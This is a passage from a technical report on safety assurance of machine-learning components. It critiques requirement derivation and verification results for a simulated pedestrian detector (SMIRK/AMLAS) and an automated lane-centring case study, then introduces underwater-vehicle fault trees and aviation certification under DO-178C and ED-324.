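- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
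- Place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- Process at least 10 images a second.

Under four robustness requirements, the component must perform as required throughout the ODD and identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. People sitting or lying on the road are out of scope.

The 80-metre range roughly matches the four-second threshold, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. But the ODD also includes pedestrians running towards the car at almost 15 km/h. They are four seconds from the car at about 94 metres, where none of the limits on detection and position apply.

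The five-image rule is stricter than the limit on misses. If misses were independent, a model that missed 7% of images would miss at least two in about 4% of five-image sequences, but the rule allows only 1%. Long runs of misses are the main danger because, at 10 images a second, a single miss delays braking by only a tenth of a second.

### Tracing requirements into the data

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under four headings from AMLAS: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. A matrix links the data requirements to the model requirements they support. It has no column for the requirement that the data include images both with and without pedestrians. The developers say they added that requirement mainly to match earlier work and to pre-empt questions from assessors.

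That missing link concerns one of the weakest parts of the data, the examples without pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects someone adds to it, so the model saw very little that was not a pedestrian. About 2% of the development images had no pedestrian, and the only other object in them was a cylinder. The developers found that the model could not tell people from simple shapes until they added the cylinders. They say it is an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

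They also gave each data set its own figures, so that the model could not pass a test by recognising somebody it had seen in training:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

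### Results for the model

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in developing the model, led the verification. Their data set contained 208,884 images.

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | Model with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
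| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% in the tests | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and in later system tests the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, or about 19 images a second.

Borg and colleagues report that every requirement was met, but the full component met the five-image rule only under a looser limit than the requirement sets. The requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the test report allows 3% without explaining the change. The component failed on 2.3%. A trace link from the requirement to its test result would look complete, and someone would have to compare the numbers in both to notice the problem.

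The misses also clustered within image sequences. With the cage, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would fail, roughly a sixth of the failure rate the testers measured.

The first row of the table understates how well the model did. The developers divided the number of pedestrians found by the total number of images, including the 4% or so with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The model found 99.9% of the pedestrians present, or 98.0% with the cage.

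The testers scored each box with the overlap measure that the wildfire team used, and counted any box below 0.5 as a false positive. A badly drawn box around a real pedestrian therefore counts as one, although braking for that person would be right. With the cage on, every remaining false positive was of this kind, because the cage had rejected all the cubes and pyramids. The developers use "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" only for the car. They found this distinction so confusing for newcomers that they recommend training staff in it.

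### The construction worker

The cage solved the false-alarm problem at a cost. Within 50 metres, it raised the number of missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927.

Nearly all the extra misses were of a construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The testers also scored the model on slices of the data, including men, women and children. Misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of women rose from 74 to 87. The autoencoder probably treated the construction worker as an anomaly because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images, though Borg and colleagues do not discuss the result.

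The published results do not include the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but it can be estimated. The three pedestrian figures used for verification followed the same routes, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the 87,000 pedestrian images at that range. Almost all of the worker's 2,600 misses must be within that range, which gives a rate of about 9%. That is above the 7% limit and conflicts with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

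The developers checked the limits separately only for children, whom they called the most troublesome slice. The component detected the boy in 99.4% of the images where he was within 80 metres, but missed him in 24% of those where he was farther away. The developers treated these misses as outside the ODD, although a running pedestrian can be within four seconds of the car at that distance.

The model also performed poorly on people entering or leaving the camera's view. It missed 16% of them, and 22% with the cage. The developers recorded this in the log of expected errors and noted that partly hidden pedestrians are a known problem in object detection.

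The internal tests had not revealed the problem with the worker. In those tests, the cage added only 20 misses within 50 metres, probably because the two figures were dressed much like the people in the training data. Keeping separate figures for verification exposed the problem, but only in the detailed results, not in the overall miss rate of 3.2%.

### Tests of the whole car

For stage 6, the developers ran the complete system in 38 scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. They chose these from 2,754 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of values occurred at least once. They then ran all 38 again with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

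SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it braked at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. Four of those scenarios involved the construction worker, so the misses in the image tests did not show up in these runs.

Two of the 25 still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres a second (about 58 km/h). No braking system could have stopped in time. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 metres a second to about 3. Both count as passes because the system requirement is to start braking, and SMIRK did so. Since a car can meet this requirement and still hit somebody at 58 km/h, a safety case for the whole car would also need an argument about how often pedestrians appear that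 close.

The simulator limits what these tests can prove. It gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes another, much simpler one. The developers acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

### Where the 93% came from

Borg and colleagues say they took their accuracy threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance, in which a component must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues, who wrote the guidance, adapted that example from a study of self-driving cars at pedestrian crossings, and wrote that their examples are only illustrative. Another of their examples requires pedestrian detection to be 80% accurate, because the system decides by majority over several images.

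SMIRK's developers say that they validated the 93% threshold empirically, first in a feasibility study and later in the system tests. The AMLAS guidance lists expert review and simulation as the two common methods for checking model requirements, and describes simulation as building a system that meets the requirements and watching what happens. But the model that drove SMIRK's simulated car scored 96%, so its success is evidence that a model with that score is good enough for these scenarios. To test the threshold, the developers would have needed to run a model that only just reached 93%, and they do not report doing so.

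Deriving the figure from the hazard would have been difficult, because the system requirement contains no rate. "If and only if" allows no misses and no ghost braking, while the model requirements allow some of both. The two could still fit together, since a car that misses a pedestrian in one image can brake on the next. An argument of that kind would have to state how many images in a row the car can afford to lose at each speed and distance. SMIRK's safety case has the five-image rule, which is the right sort of requirement, but no calculation that connects it to stopping distances. (Engineers working on automated lane centring have published a numerical derivation from hazard to model.)

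The evidence that these were the right requirements came from workshops and a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately and then compared their findings. The inspection led to the robustness requirements on size and appearance, and the results for the construction worker are directly relevant to the appearance requirement.

### Trading missed pedestrians against false alarms

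Reducing one of the two hazards increases the other. A detector that reports a pedestrian on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but brake more often for objects such as traffic cones. At least three technical choices in SMIRK determine the balance between these errors.

By default, YOLOv5 chooses among versions of the trained model using a score that gives 90% of its weight to a measure that rewards tightly fitting boxes. Borg and colleagues replaced this score with average precision at 50% overlap, which summarises how well a model finds pedestrians without false positives across all confidence levels. They preferred a simple score because it is easier to explain in a safety case. They also warn that the choice of score builds in fundamental trade-offs and that the whole team has to agree on it. Average precision does not reflect how severe each hazard is or whether the driver can correct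 it, so choosing a model by this score settles part of the trade-off without considering either.

SMIRK's network gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the developers counted anything above 0.448 as a pedestrian. They chose this threshold because it kept false positives on part of the development data to 0.1% of images. The limit on false positives therefore determined the threshold, which in turn determined the miss rate. On the internal test images, which included new shapes such as cones and spheres, the model alone produced four times as many false positives as the limit allowed.

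Finally, the developers had to choose the reconstruction error above which the cage would reject an image. They set this cut-off at roughly the point where the cage rejected as many images as there were anomalies in the validation data. On the verification images within 80 metres, the cage then removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, about nine for every false positive removed.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the car meets pedestrians compared with other objects. About 96% of those images showed a pedestrian, so the cage had far more chances to reject a person than a shape. The same imbalance makes the model's false positives look rare, because the 0.21% rate is a share of all images. Roughly half of those false positives were pyramids, and the rest were badly drawn boxes around the boy. The pyramids alone come to about 3% of the images without a pedestrian.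 If most radar alerts on a road came from signs and animals, the cage would prevent far more ghost braking for each person it wrongly rejected. SMIRK's ODD does not include an estimate of how often the car would meet pedestrians or other objects.

### The driver and the companies

SMIRK is designed to favour avoiding ghost braking. A possible reason, based on the hazard ratings, is that the driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot undo an emergency stop. The safety case therefore depends partly on the driver paying attention. This assumption is more reasonable than it was in Tempe, because SMIRK only assists someone who is already driving. However, the developers set no requirement for what drivers must know about the system, and did not test how quickly people would react when it failed to brake.

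Organisation-level requirements are otherwise few. The clearest is AMLAS's rule that verification must be sufficiently independent of development, which the project met by giving the two jobs to different companies. A company selling such a system would also need rules for approving updates and investigating crashes. SMIRK does not need them because it runs only in a simulator and has no customers.

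Responsibility was harder to trace than requirements. Readers can follow the safety evidence to individual changes in the project's online code repository. But the industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the work, so the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise weakens the study.

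### Later work on AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues describe a revised AMLAS that addresses several of these problems. Their illustration is a detector for stop signs, and they start from the hazard:

1. Decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent driver.
2. Estimate how many signs the car will pass in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them.
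3. Work out how many images of each sign the camera will capture and how many correct detections the car needs in order to respond.
4. Use the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions to find how far away detection must begin.

Paterson and colleagues arrive at a requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to 1% of images and position errors to 1.2 metres. Their work includes the reasoning that SMIRK lacked but gives no figures for the intermediate steps, so a reader cannot check that those steps lead to 95%.

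At the next level, they combine all three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. A combined score can hide poor performance on one requirement when performance on another is strong. They recognise that developers must show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three, and they list how to define precise measures for model requirements among the method's open questions.

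They suggest plotting candidate models by misses and false alarms. Developers can then discard any candidate that another beats on both counts, and choose from the rest by considering what each kind of error would make the car do. They record the reason for their choice in the development log. This would have required the SMIRK team to state how many missed pedestrians it would accept to avoid one false alarm.

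The deployment stage has changed most. Developers now keep a log of assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, and check each against the finished system. Monitoring continues after release. Automatic checks compare the component's performance with its requirements while the system runs, and people look for changes in the environment or the organisation that might make the requirements wrong. In one use of AMLAS, on software that helps diagnose prostate cancer, deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not foreseen. The software could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team returned to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

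AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as SMIRK's pedestrian detector. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

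## Automated lane centring, from a vehicle hazard to a model's accuracy figures

SMIRK's developers took their 93% from an example rather than calculating it from stopping distances. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) had already described this as a general gap in automated driving. Safety cases for vehicles set requirements on the system, and safety cases for perception set requirements on the component, but no argument joined the two. Salay and colleagues proposed a template for the missing argument.

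Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* by publishing numbers for automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. They start from how often the car may fail and derive four accuracy figures for the model that detects lane markings. They call it the first detailed case study of its kind. AMLAS calls for such requirements but does not explain how to derive them.

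Shahbeigi and colleagues' case study is a derivation on paper, with no results from a trained detector. The numbers are public, so anyone can redo the calculation. The checks below are new to this report, and they show that several steps do not hold as published, although some of the final figures may still be good enough.

### From the vehicle to the lane detector

The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a steady 31 metres a second (112 km/h) in a 3.7-metre lane on a US highway. Overtaking is out of scope. A camera sends images to the lane detector, the machine-learning component. A lane tracker uses the detected markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller then steers.

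| Level | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (S-SR001) | Keep the car's outline inside the safe drivable area | Probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ an hour |
| Perception (P-SR001) | Do not let the lateral error exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row | Probability of failure 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ an hour |
| Perception (P-SR002) | Do not extrapolate old markings for too long | 0.94 seconds |
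| Component (MLC-SR001) | Place the markings on both sides accurately enough | 0.66 m |
| Component (MLC-SR002) | Do not mistake debris or scraps of paint for markings | 30 cm threshold |
| Component (MLC-SR003) | Detect the markings that matter for safety | Defines a missed marking |
| Component (MLC-SR004) | Do not go too long without detecting a marking | Fewer than 94 frames in a row |
| Model (ML-SR001) | Classification accuracy | At least 0.889 |
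| Model (ML-SR002) | Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Model (ML-SR003) | Precision | Above 0.995 |
| Model (ML-SR004) | Mean squared error in the position of detected markings | Below "0.66 m" |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour means one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11 billion kilometres at this speed. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in 2025, Waymo's fleet would need about 67 years to drive that far. Road testing alone cannot realistically establish such a rate, so engineers have to derive limits for the parts and test each part against its limit.

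Perception gets a little under half of the vehicle's risk budget. Shahbeigi and colleagues took their budgeting approach from earlier work on self-driving cars and divided the budget using published component failure rates. They leave the details to a longer paper, so readers cannot see what share the steering controller gets.

They do not state the camera's frame rate either, but they treat 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. The lateral error may therefore exceed 0.66 metres for up to 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

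A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres to spare. But the perception requirement does not limit how large the error may grow during those 1.43 seconds. The case study gives the car a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If that is the limit on sideways acceleration, a controller that reacted at full strength to a badly wrong estimate could move the car 0.95 metres sideways in about 0.8 seconds. To get from the perception requirement to the vehicle requirement, engineers would have to assume that the controller reacts more gently, and the published derivation does not state that assumption.

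A fuller derivation could also start from a wider set of hazards. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) applied several hazard analysis methods to the same function and derived safety requirements from the results. Deriving figures for the parts from a vehicle-level figure is difficult with or without machine learning. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that tracing system-level measures through design and testing is a challenge however engineers build the system.

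### Writing a requirement for a component that is sometimes wrong

Engineers often write requirements in a fixed sentence form, such as the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). An EARS requirement might be that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall send their positions to the lane tracker. A detector could arguably meet this requirement even if it sent the wrong positions half the time.

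Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore propose a longer form for component requirements. They based it on FRET, a template for components that always behave the same way, and added fields for errors and data. The examples below come from different parts of their case study.

| Field, in order | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Highway in sunshine |
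| Condition | What triggers it | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | The quantity that engineers measure | Lateral displacement |
| SHALL + relation | How the metric must compare with the limit | Shall not exceed |
| Acceptance criteria | The limit | 0.66 m |
| Input number | The number of inputs over which it applies | 143 frames in a row |
| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ an hour |
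| Confidence | How firmly it must hold | At least 90% of the time |

The input number improves on a plain accuracy figure because a single bad frame does little harm on a highway, but a long run of them can steer the car out of its lane. The context field also shows where a test result applies.

Shahbeigi and colleagues are less clear about the confidence field, which they describe both as how often a requirement must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement, including its probability of failure. A brake that works 90% of the time is different from a brake that engineers are 90% sure about. They leave this field to later work, and none of the four model requirements has a confidence value. Without one, a model that gets 90 of 100 test images right passes the 0.889 limit, though its true accuracy could easily be 0.85.

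The component requirements also have to cover different kinds of error. A false negative is a marking the detector misses, and a false positive is one it reports where none exists. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider missed markings, entirely spurious markings and false markings close to the car the most dangerous, because these can shift the estimated lane centre and pull the car sideways. A false marking farther away matters less. They recommend setting the limit for each kind of error partly according to its danger, but precision counts all false positives equally.

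### The trace table and its reasons

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including correct decisions that no marking is present. Recall is the share of real markings that the model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. A table in the case study links these figures to the component requirements and gives a code for the paragraph that justifies each link.

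| Component requirement | Reason for it | Linked model requirements | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLC-SR001: position | J1: applies the perception limit to both sides of the lane | Accuracy; recall; precision; position error | J1; J6; J6; J7 |
| MLC-SR002: false markings | J3: 30 cm is the minimum length of a standard intermittent marking | Recall; precision | J5 |
| MLC-SR003: missed markings | J4: the detector must find safety-critical markings reliably | Recall; precision | J5 |
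| MLC-SR004: long gaps | J2: errors that last are worse than isolated ones | Recall; precision; position error | J6; J6; J7 |

This is more useful than SMIRK's matrix, which gives no reasons for its links. Hawkins and Shahbeigi call for such reasons in their survey.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Developers must trace each refined requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error, and justify that the refined requirements are reasonable. They must also tell the team responsible for the whole system if the component meets its requirements in only part of its operating conditions.

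Two references in the lane-centring table are faulty. The link to the accuracy requirement cites J1 in the subsection on model requirements, but no paragraph there has that label. The reasoning itself exists, so this is a small slip, and software could find it. The second fault is harder to spot. The table links the limit on long gaps to the limit on position error and cites J7, but in J7 the position limit is derived only from MLC-SR001. Knowing that the model places detected markings accurately does not help anyone decide how long it may go without detecting one.

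### How a budget becomes an error rate

Two intermediate limits determine most of the model's figures. At most 0.798 of frames may have no detection, and at most 0.027 may contain a detection error. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe the method but do not print the full equations. The two equations below reproduce their figures to three decimal places.

For long gaps, let p be the chance that a frame has no detection. The chance of 94 such frames in a row must stay within a budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰:

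p⁹⁴ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≤ 0.798

This treats frames as independent, but the car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so consecutive images are almost identical. If faded paint or low sun hides a marking in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

The 94 frames include those in which the detector correctly reports no marking, because the tracker must extrapolate then too. A 30-metre stretch of road with no paint would therefore break the requirement however good the model was, so the limit depends on an assumption about road maintenance.

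For detection errors, Shahbeigi and colleagues do allow for persistence. They assume that the chance of an error grows by 5% with each frame, and multiply the chances over 143 frames:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≤ 0.027

A probability cannot exceed 1, but if p is 0.027, the factors pass 1 after about 75 frames, and the last is nearly 28. These large factors cancel out most of the small ones at the start, so p has to be very low to keep the product within the budget.

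The obvious repair is to cap each factor at 1. This raises the highest permitted error rate to about 0.24, nine times the published figure. After about 29 wrong frames in a row, an error is then certain to continue for the rest of the run, so the calculation effectively covers only the first 0.3 seconds.

| Assumptions | Highest permitted error rate |
|---|---|
| As published: 5% growth, budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.027 |
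| Same, with a budget of 10⁻³ | 0.030 |
| Same as published, with 4% growth | 0.053 |
| Same as published, with no factor above 1 | 0.24 |
| Independent frames | 0.86 |

The second row is the most worrying for a safety argument. Making the budget more than a million times looser hardly changes the result, so the published error rate is almost unrelated to the hazard it is supposed to control. Reducing the growth rate by one percentage point, however, nearly doubles the result. Shahbeigi and colleagues call their growth model conservative but give no data or source for the 5%.

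### From 0.027 to an accuracy of 0.889

An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the required accuracy is only 0.889. That allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times as high. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". They do not name the mitigations, estimate their effect or report the validation results.

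Mitigations can justify a looser limit on a model. If a separate monitor catches 99 of every 100 long runs of errors, the detector can produce 100 times as many. But mitigations cannot explain the difference here. With an error rate of 0.111, the published formula gives a "probability" of about 4 × 10⁷⁸, which no monitor could bring within the budget. If each factor is capped at 1, the result is about 10⁻²², which is far within the budget even without a monitor.

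So 0.889 may be strict enough, though not for the reason given. It would no longer be strict enough if errors grew by about 13% a frame instead of 5%, and a team would have to measure the growth rate on real video. The reference to validation results is also a concern, because if developers relax a limit based on the accuracy their model achieved, the requirement partly reflects the model's performance, and meeting it is weaker evidence that the car is safe.

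Accuracy is also a poor measure of how long errors last. Suppose a detector is perfect except that low sun blinds it for 1.5 seconds once every ten hours. It gets about 99.996% of frames right, but it breaks the 143-frame limit 0.1 times an hour, about 20 million times the permitted rate. A detector that gets exactly every tenth frame wrong is only 90% accurate, but it never produces two wrong frames in a row.

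Shahbeigi and colleagues put cases like the low sun in a separate class of systematic failures, which certain inputs trigger every time. They argue that no probability can bound these failures and that developers must eliminate them. Any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and developers must then repeat the safety process. This is in effect an organisation-level requirement, since somebody must have the authority to reopen the process when a release is due, but the case study does not specify who.

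A requirement on how long errors last would relate more directly to the hazard. Let p be the error rate and q the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another wrong one. If q stays constant, the chance of 143 wrong frames in a row is p × q¹⁴². With an error rate of 0.111, q can be at most about 0.874, and with an error rate of 0.027, at most about 0.883. Cutting the error rate to a quarter therefore barely raises the limit on q, and in either case errors can last no more than about eight frames on average. Developers could measure q on recorded drives, where errors may cluster as SMIRK's did.

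### Recall and precision

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive recall and precision by exploring combinations of missed markings, false markings and correct rejections that satisfy both the 0.798 and 0.027 limits. They do not list the combinations or explain how they chose among them.

Meeting the resulting figures does not guarantee that the model stays within the error limits they were derived from. On a well-marked highway, almost every frame contains markings, so a recall of 0.910 allows the model to miss them in 9% of frames, more than three times the 0.027 limit on all detection errors. Recall and precision at their minimum values keep errors within 0.027 only if fewer than about 29% of frames contain markings. The requirements do not include this assumption, which is unlikely to hold for lane centring.

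The recall and precision requirements make the accuracy requirement redundant, even though it has the longest justification. A model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.905, even in the worst case, where every frame contains a marking. Any model that meets those two requirements therefore also meets the accuracy requirement of 0.889.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) see a related weakness in the usual measures of lane detection. They argue in *LSM* that the field has developed safety measures for detecting objects but still lacks adequate ones for detecting lanes, and they propose a new measure.

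### A limit on position in the wrong unit

The last model requirement limits the mean squared error of detected markings to 0.66 metres, averaged over the left and right markings in each image. This error is the average of the squared distances between detected and real markings. Shahbeigi and colleagues chose this measure because squaring penalises large errors, and they set the limit to match the 0.66 metres in the perception requirement.

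But mean squared error is measured in square metres, so the two numbers are not equivalent. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is over the limit. Squaring the 0.66-metre limit would give a threshold of about 0.44 square metres.

Even with that correction, a limit on average error cannot replace a limit on maximum error. Suppose the model places every marking 0.8 metres too far to the left. Its mean squared error is 0.64, so it passes. The estimated lane centre is also off by 0.8 metres in every frame, and the perception requirement fails after 1.43 seconds of driving. A car that followed the estimate closely would be 15 centimetres from crossing the line.

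A better test, based on the perception requirement, is to count how often the error exceeds 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. Developers would need continuous video for this, because shuffled single images contain no consecutive frames. The choice of measure therefore creates a data requirement. Shahbeigi and colleagues plan to derive data requirements in later work.

### Runs of frames and hours of driving

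The vehicle and perception budgets are for an hour of driving, but when Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate the error rate, they apply the figure of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single run of 143 frames. At 100 frames a second, an hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of that length. Allowing 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each run gives a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, roughly 320 times the perception budget and 150 times the budget for the whole vehicle.

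Even this count is lenient, because a bad run can start at any frame and may cross from one of the 2,500 slots into the next.

If the figure is instead an hourly share for the detector, each run should get only about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. The published error rate would fall only from 0.027 to 0.026, because its formula is so insensitive to the budget. The limit on frames without a detection would fall from 0.798 to about 0.73. With the growth formula corrected, the permitted error rate would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19, so an accuracy of 0.889 would still be enough.

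Correcting the units therefore does not invalidate the accuracy figure, but this is only clear once the correction is made. The wildfire service's monthly limit on false alarms needed a similar conversion.

### Dividing the ODD into partial domains

The four figures apply only to a baseline set of conditions, which Shahbeigi and colleagues call POD0. A partial operational domain (POD) is a subset of the ODD, such as a highway in sunshine. To cover the rest of the ODD, they add further PODs step by step:

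1. Arrange the conditions in a tree, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions (including weather) and moving objects.
2. Change at least one attribute that affects the model, for example from sun to rain, to create a new POD.
3. Attach a set of model requirements to it, or extend an existing set to cover it.
4. Merge it with the earlier PODs and continue until together they cover every condition relevant to the model.

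The result is a list that pairs each set of model requirements with the PODs where they apply. AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. Here, robustness means meeting performance requirements in every POD.

This prevents good results in common conditions from hiding bad ones elsewhere. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.95 in sunshine and 0.60 in rain, and it rains for a tenth of the driving time. Its overall accuracy is 0.915, which passes, even though the model clearly fails in the rain. In SMIRK, an average hid the poor result for the construction worker in the same way.

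The main drawback is the number of combinations, since ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 possible PODs. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit this number by leaving out attributes that do not affect the model. Road surface quality belongs in the tree, for instance, but air temperature may not. Machine-learning engineers, safety engineers and specialists in the field must make these choices together and record the excluded attributes.

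That record matters for traceability because every exclusion is an assumption that can turn out to be false. Air temperature may have no direct effect on a neural network, but frost on the lens could affect it. An engineer investigating failures on cold mornings can use the record to find out who excluded temperature and why. When a new attribute proves relevant, the team must update the tree and the requirements attached to it.

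Parts of this method are still unfinished. The case study does not specify the PODs in detail or give separate figures for rain. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) describes a way to represent the things that degrade a camera's image, and their combinations, so that developers can derive robustness requirements. Shahbeigi and colleagues cite it for choosing the attributes. *CUBICS* (2026) also takes account of the situation when estimating the performance of safety-relevant components.

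Another open question is how to combine the PODs into a single failure rate. The vehicle's budget applies "under all conditions defined in the ODD". This could mean that the car must meet the budget in every POD, or on average over an hour of typical driving. The second reading requires knowing how much time the car spends in each POD, which the tree does not show.

### A hazard study and fault tree for an underwater vehicle

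Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a different method to get from hazard to model. Their main example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. They start with events that must not happen on a mission, such as missing an important asset, colliding with something or getting too close to an asset.

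The next step is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts go through the data that passes between components and ask what would happen if it was late, wrong or missing. For example, a misclassification could make the object detector output a wrong value, which could lead to erratic navigation or a collision. The study also lists mitigations, including acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

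Next they write out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence and join the chains into a fault tree. The tree has the hazard at the top and component failures at the bottom, with logic gates between them. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough, so small probabilities roughly add. At an AND gate, all the failures must happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Engineers can calculate upwards from component failures to the hazard, or work downwards from an acceptable hazard rate, trying different allocations until they find a practical one.

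In the lane-centring case, a tree like this would have shown which part of the 10⁻⁸ belongs to the controller. A monitor would have appeared as an AND gate with its own failure rate, which a reader could question. The tree would also have made it easier to discuss whether the monitor is independent, since heavy rain might cause both the lane detector and a monitor that uses the same camera to fail. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) connects the two approaches by linking events in a fault tree to ODD attributes such as rain and fog.

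At the bottom of the tree, Dong and colleagues use the probability that the model misclassifies a random input from actual operation. They call the distribution of those inputs the operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often the model is wrong in each, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that region occur.

Weighting regions by how often they occur in operation can change the estimated error. In a small demonstration, their model classified points in a square. Its average error was 0.30% when regions were weighted equally, but its estimated error in operation was 0.49%, because it made most of its mistakes where points were most common. PODs don't include how often each condition occurs, but an average over the operational profile can hide a dangerous rare condition that a separate POD would reveal, so the two methods would work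 better together.

Dong and colleagues' work is less useful for errors that persist, because their measure assumes that successive inputs are independent. That assumption suits separate objects better than 100 nearly identical images a second. Lane centring also depends on the position of objects, the timing of detections and tracking, but they develop the argument only for classification and leave the rest to later work.

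They also give no figure for the top of their tree. They discuss several principles for setting one, such as requiring the vehicle to be at least as safe as a comparable existing system, and suggest comparing it with human divers and remote operators. But they urge the industry to start collecting data on how often divers and operators have accidents during inspections, because there is little so far.

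## Aviation, where requirements were once traced to every line of code

The lane-centring derivation ends with target figures for a model. Aircraft makers must also show that the software they install does what its requirements specify and nothing else. For conventional software, they do this largely by tracing requirements to every line of code. Regulators and manufacturers are still working out what should replace this tracing for neural networks.

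### From requirement to code and back

DO-178C is the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software. Engineers first give the software a level from A to E according to how much harm a failure could do, with A for failures that could destroy the aircraft. They then turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and those into source code. They test the program against both the high-level and low-level requirements.

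Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, summarises the principle as tracing every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Tracing code back to requirements shows why it was written and can expose code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover routine that lets a technician silence a warning.

Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code runs during the tests. Code that the tests never run may be dead, or a requirement or test may be missing. DO-178C relaxes these demands for less critical software. At Level D, which applies to software whose failure would have minor effects, it requires neither structural coverage nor tracing down to source code.

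Neither check works for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and engineers can trace all of it to a requirement to run the network. But the same lines execute whether the network finds a runway or misses it. The difference comes from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can link a particular weight to a particular requirement. Coverage is no more informative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

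### The chain in the draft standard

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main project is a standard for aviation systems that use machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, centres on the ML constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Engineers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance.

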